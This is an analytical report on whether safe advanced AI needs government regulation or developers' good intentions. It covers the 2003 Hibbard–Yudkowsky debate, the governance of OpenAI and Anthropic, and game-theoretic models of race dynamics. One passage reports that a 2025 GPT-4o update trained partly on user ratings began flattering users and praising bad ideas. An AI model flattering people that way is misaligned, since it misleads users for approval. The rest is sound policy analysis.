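# Government Regulation or Researchers' Good Intentions: What Safe Advanced AI Requires

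## What is the dispute about, and where did it begin?

Artificial intelligence that matches or surpasses humans at most kinds of thinking could do great harm if its builders get it wrong. People who study it have disagreed for more than twenty years about who should prevent that harm. Some think such AI will be safe only through democratic politics, including public movements, laws and a government agency that enforces them. Others would rely on the competence and values of the people who build it, and on the rules those people impose on themselves. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), had an early and unusually clear version of this argument by email in May 2003.

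In this report, *advanced AI* means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual work, or nearly does. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. The distinction matters for policy because people may be able to notice and fix the mistakes of a system about as capable as they are, but may not get that chance with a far more capable one. *Frontier developers* are the companies and laboratories that train the most capable models of their time.

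*Self-regulation* means rules that researchers or companies set, check and enforce for themselves, with no legal penalty for a breach. A company that dislikes its own safety policy can rewrite it. A *voluntary commitment* is a public safety promise that no law obliges a company to keep. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, consists of such promises. President Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, but no court will enforce it. A *regulatory agency* is a public body with legal power to inspect, demand information, approve or forbid, and punish. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can stop a drug company from selling a new medicine.

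### The two disputants

Hibbard was the principal author of several open-source data visualisation programs at Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center. In Muehlhauser's interview *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard said the central point of his 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines* was the need for public education about, and control over, AI above the human level. He added that since his first paper on future AI, in 2001, he had thought its largest risks were political rather than technical.

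According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as SIAI is now called, Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years he came to see a problem in aligning such an AI with human values, or getting it to want what is good for people, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem.

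Hibbard attacked Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length treatise that SIAI launched on 15 June 2001, in the middle of this change of mind. The treatise uses "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, once the AI can make plans in the real world. Most of the text is about how to design an AI's goals, with a short chapter on policy near the end.

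### What *Creating Friendly AI* said about regulation

The policy chapter gives a minus sign to regulation and to "relinquishment", the attempt to keep a technology from ever arriving. It gives a plus sign to "selective support", which means choosing the technology one favours and speeding up its development, as SIAI was trying to do with Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky began his three pages on regulation by arguing that one force already favoured safety. The most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were "most likely to be able to handle the problems of Friendly AI". He thought a committee, or Congress, would enforce whatever guidelines its members found most plausible.

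Yudkowsky worried that a mandatory design feature could sound plausible and still be wrong. Every proposal he had heard for one involved a safeguard that was supposed to be unbreakable or impossible to remove, in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. He thought that people find such absolute rules comforting, but that the rules mistakenly assume an AI has an innate urge to dominate, which its makers must restrain. His own design aimed at an AI that wanted to be benevolent and could repair errors in its own goals. A legislator who thought in terms of restraint would see that capacity for repair as a loophole and close it.

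Yudkowsky did describe a case in which a review board would help. If there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board, the board would do some good, even if it understood the theory no better than the average researcher. But it would also cause disorder by imposing its ideas on all the other projects, and Yudkowsky thought this harm outweighed the benefit. He preferred to trust the process by which the smartest researchers end up with the most advanced projects. His concession matters more as the number of leading developers grows, because it becomes likelier that at least one of them is less competent than a decent inspector.

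Yudkowsky also did not believe anyone could write a law that would both guarantee a Friendly AI if obeyed and let a court verify that it had been obeyed. He took a contrasting example from safety guidelines for nanotechnology, the engineering of molecular machines, which recommend that any device able to copy itself encrypt its own blueprint, so that a copying error scrambles the whole. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a device does this, but nobody can check in the same way whether programmers have deceived themselves about what they are teaching an AI. He compared a Friendliness law to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code in cleanly separated parts. Programmers who grasp the idea will try to do so anyway, and the rest will produce code that only looks modular.

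A guarantee is a very high bar. Legislatures pass building codes because they make fires rarer, even though they can't guarantee that a house will never burn. Yudkowsky demanded a guarantee because he expected AI might improve enormously past the human level, very quickly by human timescales, in which case there might be no chance to recover from a single failure. A reader who expects slower progress, with smaller failures along the way, has less reason to demand one.

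Yudkowsky also argued that official endorsement of any single theory would halt the development of a young science and make influence matter more than ideas. He did not want even his own theory written into law, because he expected to improve on it. Where outside pressure on AI projects could do good, he considered informal pressure from people free to judge each project on its merits "strongly preferable" to formal requirements. He predicted that if anyone tried to get Congress to enforce a set of regulations, the final set would be "completely unworkable".

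### Hibbard's objection

Hibbard (2003) posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to two mailing lists on 9 May 2003. He called SIAI's neglect of the political process a fundamental error and wrote that history "vividly teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals". He argued that the largest AIs would have the values of the corporations and governments that owned them, whatever the researchers wanted. He thought only a strong public movement driving government regulation could make those owners protect everyone's interests. The regulation had to include an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

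Hibbard quoted the 2001 text accurately, but his reply does not quite address it. Yudkowsky had written about the *ability* of the brightest researchers; "good intentions" is Hibbard's phrase. Hibbard also chose the word "unnecessary" to summarise SIAI's view of regulation, whereas Yudkowsky's complaint was that regulation would do damage. The objection is still valid, though Hibbard only half-stated the reason. Researchers' ability to solve a problem protects the public only if they also want to solve it and their employers let them, and Yudkowsky's pages on regulation do not argue that either condition holds.

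Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied within a day that governments deserve no more trust than individuals, that the real danger is people destroying the world by accident, and that Hibbard was picturing a different kind of AI. Hibbard's answer of 11 May 2003, under the same heading, granted the point about governments. He wrote that he had never thought safety was certain, but that unsafe AI was certain unless a broad political movement succeeded in democratic government.

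### Three policy choices

The thread went on for weeks. On 26 May, again in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) wrote that the public had only three broad policy options: prohibit AI, allow it without regulation, or allow it and regulate it.

He named Bill Joy, a software engineer whose essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" had appeared in *Wired* (2000), as a supporter of prohibition. Joy's proposal was somewhat milder than a ban on AI. He wanted "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", including genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His models were the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons and the later international conventions on biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that technologies with large commercial markets would be harder to police than weapons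 and would need inspection on an unprecedented scale. He also asked scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle even if they suffered for it, so even his case for stopping relied partly on researchers' consciences.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky agreed that a ban on AI would fail. Hibbard thought people would want the wealth and leisure AI brings, and that outlaws could build it anyway as the technology matured. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that computing power would keep growing, putting AI within reach first of nations that ignored a ban, then of factions, and finally of a lone hacker in a basement.

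Hibbard ascribed the policy of allowing AI without regulation to SIAI and to most members of SL4, one of the two mailing lists. He considered it politically impossible because science fiction had primed the public to fear thinking machines. Once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence, he argued, voters would no more accept unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. He also thought the policy would almost guarantee disaster, since wealthy institutions would have motives to build unsafe AI, and even well-meaning ones might compromise safety for "mildly selfish motives".

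That left regulation, which Hibbard recommended without enthusiasm as the least bad option. He thought it would be counterproductive in 2003, when there were many experiments but nothing near real intelligence. The need would become serious when machines started to show real intelligence, which he placed decades away. He expected years or decades more to pass before AI became vastly superhuman, which is now called a slow takeoff and would give the public time to react. Hibbard accepted that regulation would come too late to matter in a fast takeoff of days or months.

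His case works by elimination, so it is only as strong as his case against the two alternatives. He put the probability of unsafe AI in the absence of regulation close to 1.0 but offered no calculation for it. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has since moved from one end of his list of options to the other, and now holds that the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved the alignment problem. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning. Hibbard mentions in his 2003 critique that members of SL4 had bristled at testimony about AI before Congressman Brad Sherman's committee. In January 2026 Sherman held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, in the chambers of Congress, as Yudkowsky,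 So8res and Sabien (2026) recall in an essay of the same title.

### Three claims that can come apart

Hibbard made three claims without separating them. The first is that developers' goodwill, even when it is real, is not enough to make advanced AI safe. The second is that the public must supply what is missing, through movements and elected government. The third is that a public agency with the power to inspect and punish can do the job, which assumes that it can understand the systems well enough and act soon enough.

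A reader may accept one of these and reject another, as the disputants themselves did. Yudkowsky agreed that goodwill is not enough, since he feared accidents by people who meant no harm, but he rejected the agency because he doubted that officials could tell a safe design from an unsafe one. A company might welcome an expert regulator but want it kept well away from popular movements. Others may think that courts and insurers could restrain developers without a new agency. Someone who wants AI development halted can believe in public politics while doubting that any agency could ever certify a superintelligence as safe. A halt needs enforcement too, but the rule is simpler to enforce because inspectors only have to find out whether anyone is building the forbidden system, not how it would behave.

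Hibbard was extreme about the need for politics but claimed less for the agency, admitting that regulation was "not guaranteed" to work. Failed agencies therefore do not refute him, though enough of them would make his remedy hardly worth having. His claim about politics would be false if a developer built advanced AI safely with no public pressure and no regulator.

Hibbard wanted regulation to wait until machines showed real intelligence. By December 2026 they do, and several frontier developers are themselves asking for binding rules. The US government has so far preferred pledges to such rules. On 3 December, the White House announced that the six signatories of its accord are to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline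 for finishing their work.

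## Who decides what a powerful AI is built to do?

Hibbard's distrust of good intentions rested on an argument about ownership. Hibbard expected individual researchers to have the breakthrough ideas, and he expected many of them to want an AI that served humanity at large. He thought their wishes would count for little, because somebody else would own the computers. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Individual researchers make the breakthroughs that lead to advanced AI.
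2. Wealthy organisations get hold of the breakthroughs. Researchers publish them, make them as paid employees or sell them, or a government seizes them.
3. The most powerful AIs run on machines that only wealthy organisations can afford. Hibbard contrasted the $5,000 computer on a researcher's desk with a $5,000,000,000 one.
4. The organisation sets the aims of the AI it owns. A company's aim is profit, and a government's is political and military power.
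5. So the researchers' values do not decide what the most powerful AIs do.

A conscientious researcher loses control of an idea when someone else pays to run it, even if nobody involved means harm. Hibbard wanted AI law to resemble the laws on cars, household chemicals and pollution, which bind a manufacturer whatever its engineers believe.

### How ideas reach the organisations with the computers

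The design behind today's language models followed two of Hibbard's routes at once. Eight researchers working at Google devised the transformer, a kind of neural network, and published it in 2017. A year later OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, used it to build the first of its GPT models. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and promised its founders an ethics board as part of the deal. The founders later spent years negotiating for more legal independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021.

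Seizure has the weakest support. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, predicted that if SIAI ever got to real AI first, the US government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He cited the case of George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. The government ordered Davida to keep the invention secret but withdrew the order within months, after the university protested. Hibbard added that officials had largely given up trying to suppress cryptography. A government can also pressure a developer without seizing anything. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic named the Pentagon among the risks to its business when it prepared to go public. The argument doesn't depend on seizure, since one route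 is enough.

In the same 2005 essay, Hibbard doubted that a small institute could beat rivals as rich as Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. Small groups of safety-minded researchers did reach the front of the field, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. But they did so with money from companies Hibbard had named, with Microsoft backing OpenAI and Google backing Anthropic.

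Hibbard's five-billion-dollar computer now looks modest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Developers seldom publish such figures, but Anthropic's contracts indicate the scale since then. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the company's October filing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts its total commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is about fourteen times the price of Hibbard's computer.

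Much of this money pays for answering customers' requests rather than training. Hibbard had that use in mind too. He thought the dangerous AIs would be those that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people, and that only wealthy organisations would operate them.

He did not foresee that some owners would give their models away. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, among others, have published the weights of large models, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough hardware can retrain these models for other purposes, for far less than they cost to build, and the original owner no longer decides what the retrained models do.

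### The owner's aims and the AI's aims

Hibbard meant his fourth premise literally. He expected the largest AIs to learn by reinforcement, in which a system gets rewards for some results and not others, and he expected companies to reward profit. No leading developer has said that it trains a general-purpose model by rewarding it for profit. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave, and neither company makes its own revenue the model's goal.

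Commercial interests can still influence how a model is trained. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, using a training process that gave some weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter people and praise their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI hadn't intended this, but people like flattery, and a company that sells subscriptions has a reason to train its models to please users.

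The premise is easier to defend if it covers only the organisation's decisions about which model to train, what to reward and when to release it. So it matters a great deal who inside the organisation makes these decisions and whether anyone can overrule them. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to keep that power away from investors.

### OpenAI's board and its investors

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015 so that no shareholder could demand a return. By 2019 they had concluded that donations would never pay for the computers they needed, and they created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The earliest investors could earn up to a hundred times their money. Microsoft later committed about $13 billion without getting a seat on the board.

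On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the formal authority to do so, and no investor had a vote. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who would follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them held a stake in the company and expected a chance to sell some of it at a valuation of $86 billion. Altman had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

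The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman never accused him of neglecting safety, and a law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter asking for his return. Altman's return was therefore not simply a victory of profit over safety. Still, the board's legal power was of little use once the staff could move to a company that already owned the computers they needed.

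The nonprofit then nearly lost its legal power as well. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the subsidiary and turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce charity law in their states, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation that October, and the caps on investors' returns ended. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the corporation's directors and held about 26% of it, while Microsoft held about 27%.

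So investors got the caps removed, but the nonprofit kept control with the help of two elected officials. Public law therefore helped preserve OpenAI's structure, which weakens the case for citing it as a success of self-regulation.

OpenAI may soon have many more owners. It filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, when it was worth $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The company said it was in no hurry, since some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

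### Anthropic separates the money from the votes

Anthropic got to the stock market first, in November 2026, with a more elaborate defence. It raised a record $81.3 billion from the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, and gave the buyers very little say in return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company must file before such a sale, describes five classes of shares:

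| Class | Holder | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public; the founders also own some | 49.9% of the general vote, split among all holders | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
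| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects the other four. Anthropic's filing warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, by Zinner's figures, and neither has a general vote. The seven founders include several researchers. So some of the people who made the breakthroughs control the organisation that owns those breakthroughs, which Hibbard's argument does not allow for.

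Anthropic designed the trust so that people with no financial stake would choose most of the board. Existing trustees appoint new ones for renewable one-year terms. According to Lichtenberg, the four trustees serving in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a fair complaint about this list in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calling the trust a body for good governance and not for AI safety.

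The trust also has less power than its right to elect a majority of the board suggests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can choose directors and give advice, but executives and staff decide how to train Claude, Anthropic's model, under the board's supervision.

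The trust has not always had its majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported on 7 October that the trust had not filled one of its four board seats since a director resigned in May. Its appointees therefore held three of six votes, and the chief executive could normally break a tie, so for about five months the trust could not count on outvoting management.

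It is also unclear how hard the trust would be to remove. The agreement that governs it was not public when loops wrote, but loops presumed that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz read the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors much better than from the founders. But the founders' special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in their joint company, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that.

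Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would pay less for the stock as a result. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, so a member of the public harmed by Claude could not bring that suit.

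### Pressure that needs no vote

Investors without votes can still influence a company that needs revenue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) carries a Reuters report on Anthropic's prospectus, which Reuters reviewed before it was made public. Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and that a developer must keep releasing models in a "continuous and overlapping cadence" to stay among the leaders. It also said that the returns on its safety spending are unclear and that safety has to compete with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds.

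Earlier that month the company had disclosed that, in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. This is a rough measure, since some safety work needs people more than computing power. But 6% is still low for a company that warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and whose founders control it.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers have a direct interest in its growth. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, tied to agreed milestones in the delivery and deployment of AMD's chips. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers loans to help pay the rent on it and now owns about $1 billion of the stock. Zinner, who describes these deals, cautions that contractual rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

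Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in cash on hand at Anthropic before its offering, and Zinner reports that the offering and a private sale alongside it raised about $117 billion more. The total is more than three times what Anthropic's contracts require it to pay in the coming year, so no creditor is forcing the founders to rush out the next model.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, it would need more than thirteen years of total revenue to cover its $900 billion of commitments, so it has to keep growing, and it says it grows by releasing new models. The founders signed these contracts themselves, without being outvoted by investors, and in doing so made a long pause very expensive, regardless of any pressure from rivals.

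### What staff can do

Few people know how to train the most capable models, and they can resign, refuse work or warn the public. Hibbard gave this leverage little weight, but pressure from employees changed Google's plans in 2018. Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

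Later protests at Google failed. In the spring of 2024 the company dismissed about 50 workers over protests against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, and nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts. Google did not end them, and in February 2025 it deleted the weapons pledge from its principles. Fewer people had signed than in 2018, and the contracts were worth more than Maven. Employees had won the pledge in 2018 but had no way to make Google keep it.

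Warnings have also had mixed results. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI stopped enforcing these agreements after the press reported on them. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10%, according to The Straits Times. To Anthropic's credit, he could say so publicly while working there, but the company still went ahead with its share sale.

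The most powerful act of staff pressure so far was the November 2023 letter at OpenAI, which staff used to defeat the board that was supposed to restrain the company. Employees who own shares have some of the same interests as investors. Staff leverage may also be temporary, because it depends on employees being hard to replace. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI do the work of improving AI. A company that managed this would have much less to fear from a walkout.

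### How much of the argument holds

Hibbard was right that ideas flow to wealthy organisations and that only they can afford to build the most powerful systems. He was also right that the organisation decides what those systems are built to do, but wrong to assume that its funders always control it. Anthropic's founders have so far withheld voting control from their investors, and OpenAI's nonprofit has kept its right to appoint directors but gave up the caps on investors' returns. Neither arrangement has yet been put to the hard test of directors holding back a very profitable model over the objections of management and staff.

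Hibbard's conclusion therefore needs a correction. The values of a few founders, some of them researchers, may decide much of what a powerful AI is built to do, but most researchers' values do not, except when large numbers of them threaten to leave at once. For the public this is only a modest improvement on what he feared, since people outside these companies did not choose the founders or the trustees and cannot remove them.

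## Would good intentions be enough if every developer had them?

Even if the founders who control the leading AI companies all sincerely wanted to avoid a catastrophe, they could still cause one, because each decides how careful to be without controlling what the others do. If one developer spends three more months on safety tests, a less careful rival may release first. The pressure to cut safety work because rivals may get ahead is called *race dynamics*. Good intentions weaken this pressure, but how much depends on exactly what the developers want and what they believe about the risks.

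### Two developers in a race

A small game with invented numbers makes the problem concrete. Two developers compete to build a valuable AI, and each can be careful or hasty. If both are careful, they have equal odds of winning and the risk of a catastrophe is 2%. If only one is hasty, it wins 90% of the time and the risk is 10%. If both are hasty, the odds are equal again but the risk is 20%. A catastrophe hurts both developers, whoever causes it. Each developer's payoff is

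P(win) × (1 − risk) − L × risk

where P(win) is its chance of winning and L is the weight it puts on catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth nothing, and a catastrophe costs L. When L is 1, a developer fears catastrophe as much as it wants to win, and its payoffs are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| Developer is hasty | 0.71 | 0.20 |

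Each developer does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does. Both are therefore hasty and get 0.20 each, although if both were careful they would get 0.47 each and the risk would be a tenth as large. Neither can fix this alone, because a developer that becomes careful while its rival stays hasty drops to −0.01.

A fine for haste would change the result. Haste gains a developer 0.24 against a careful rival and 0.21 against a hasty one, so any fine above 0.24 makes care the better choice in both cases. Customers or insurers could impose the penalty instead of a government, by canceling contracts or raising premiums. In every case, someone has to be able to tell a hasty developer from a careful one.

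Stronger concern about catastrophe would also make developers careful. L is how bad a developer considers a catastrophe relative to how good winning is. If its rival is careful, care is worth 0.49 − 0.02L to the developer and haste is worth 0.81 − 0.10L, so care is better once L exceeds 4. If the rival is hasty, L only has to exceed 3.1. Two developers who each consider a catastrophe five times as bad as winning is good will therefore both be careful without fines.

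That result assumes developers know the true risks. If they believe every risk is half its real size, L must exceed 9 before care is always the better choice. A developer with an L of 6 would then be hasty, although with the same values it would have been careful had it known the true risks. This sort of error is plausible because people who build a technology for a living have some incentive to think well of it.

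Both developers also need to be this concerned. If one has an L of 10 and the other an L of 1, the first stays careful and the second is hasty. The careful developer cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, a worthwhile reduction, but the risk is still five times what it would be with two careful developers. The hasty developer will also probably be the one that owns the AI.

### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

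*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI and examines what makes the race more dangerous. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

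A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

They began with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ, and taking a win from a rival is worth s × e, so it gains εse/µ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those have probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n. Gain and loss balance at

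s = µ/(en)

and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en. A team with many rivals seldom expects to win, so it seldom expects to pay for its own recklessness. What it gains by overtaking someone stays the same. This is why extra teams make the race more dangerous.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones do not need to. If every team knows every capability, the best team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up: s = Δ/e, again up to 1. At full enmity, the leader can afford exactly as much safety as it has lead. With µ set to 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

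| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

"Racing to the Precipice" describes as surprising its finding that knowledge can increase the danger. The effect is easy to trace at full enmity. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, chooses a safety level of µ/n, where µ is the maximum capability and n is the number of teams. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/n. Since x can't exceed µ, learning its own capability makes almost every team less careful. When teams can also see each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader knows that slowing down slightly would make it lose.

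Adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a larger field makes a weak, risk-taking team less likely to win. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

Teams with an enmity of 1 hardly count as well-meaning, so the lower rows of the table matter more here. Even in those rows, five teams run a risk of between 20% and 45%. Teams with no enmity would have no reason to cut safety. Likewise, in the invented game, a developer that values a rival's safe success as highly as its own never gains from haste. Good people might seem to be in this position.

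A developer can have unselfish reasons to care who builds advanced AI first. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley supposes that a company puts the chance of a good outcome at about 80% if it builds the AI quickly and 60% if a rival does. By its own estimate, that company would make the world less safe if it stopped alone. This reasoning is sound if the estimate is right, but every developer can reason this way about itself, and at most one of them can be the safest. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the leading AI builders as trusting neither themselves nor each other to control AI in an unregulated race.

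*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), presents a newer model built around current conditions. It follows companies from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get there in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% risk. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month removes about 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require. Most of this difference comes from competition for the commercial prize. A smaller part comes from each company counting only its own loss, although a catastrophe would ruin all three.

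These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

Gan agrees with Armstrong and colleagues that more competitors mean more risk. In Gan's main scenario, the risk is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. Their findings on openness differ but don't conflict, because each models a different kind of openness. Armstrong and colleagues let teams see how strong their rivals are, which tells them when a race is close. Gan finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each immediately published all its findings about capabilities, because nobody could get ahead.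 Real companies publish late and keep much of their work secret, and Gan acknowledges that this brings part of the race back.

In Gan's model, companies respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the reduction in risk that the research would otherwise bring.

### Honest mistakes

Developers who felt no competitive pressure could still go wrong through honest disagreement. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. They show that if each person acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best.

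Suppose that launching a certain model would be a disaster, and that five developers want only what is good for the world but each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the model safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one of them launches it is 41%. With two developers it would be 19%, and with ten it would be 65%.

Even if every developer has good intentions, the one with the most optimistic estimate is the one that launches. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. A developer that is alone in wanting to launch should treat the others' reluctance as evidence that its estimate may be too high.

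Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. One way to apply it is to launch only if at least three of the five developers think the model is safe. The chance of a wrong launch then falls from 41% to just under 1%. That drop depends heavily on the developers' errors being independent, but developers read the same papers, use similar tests and hire each other's staff. If all five always made the same errors, the chance of a wrong launch would be 10% with or without a vote.

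*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues the other side. Rules against acting alone also stop people who are right when everyone else is wrong. If the five developers needed unanimous agreement to launch a safe model, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, they would block it 41% of the time. That would be a bad rule for most technologies, but it makes more sense when a mistaken launch could be catastrophic, because developers can still launch a blocked model later.

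### Cooperation without the state

None of this proves that developers need a government. If they would all prefer a safer race, they have a motive to arrange one themselves. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while working at OpenAI. They define cooperation as each company keeping up an acceptable level of safety work on the understanding that the others will too. The companies can still compete over everything else.

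A company has reason to cooperate, on their account, when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

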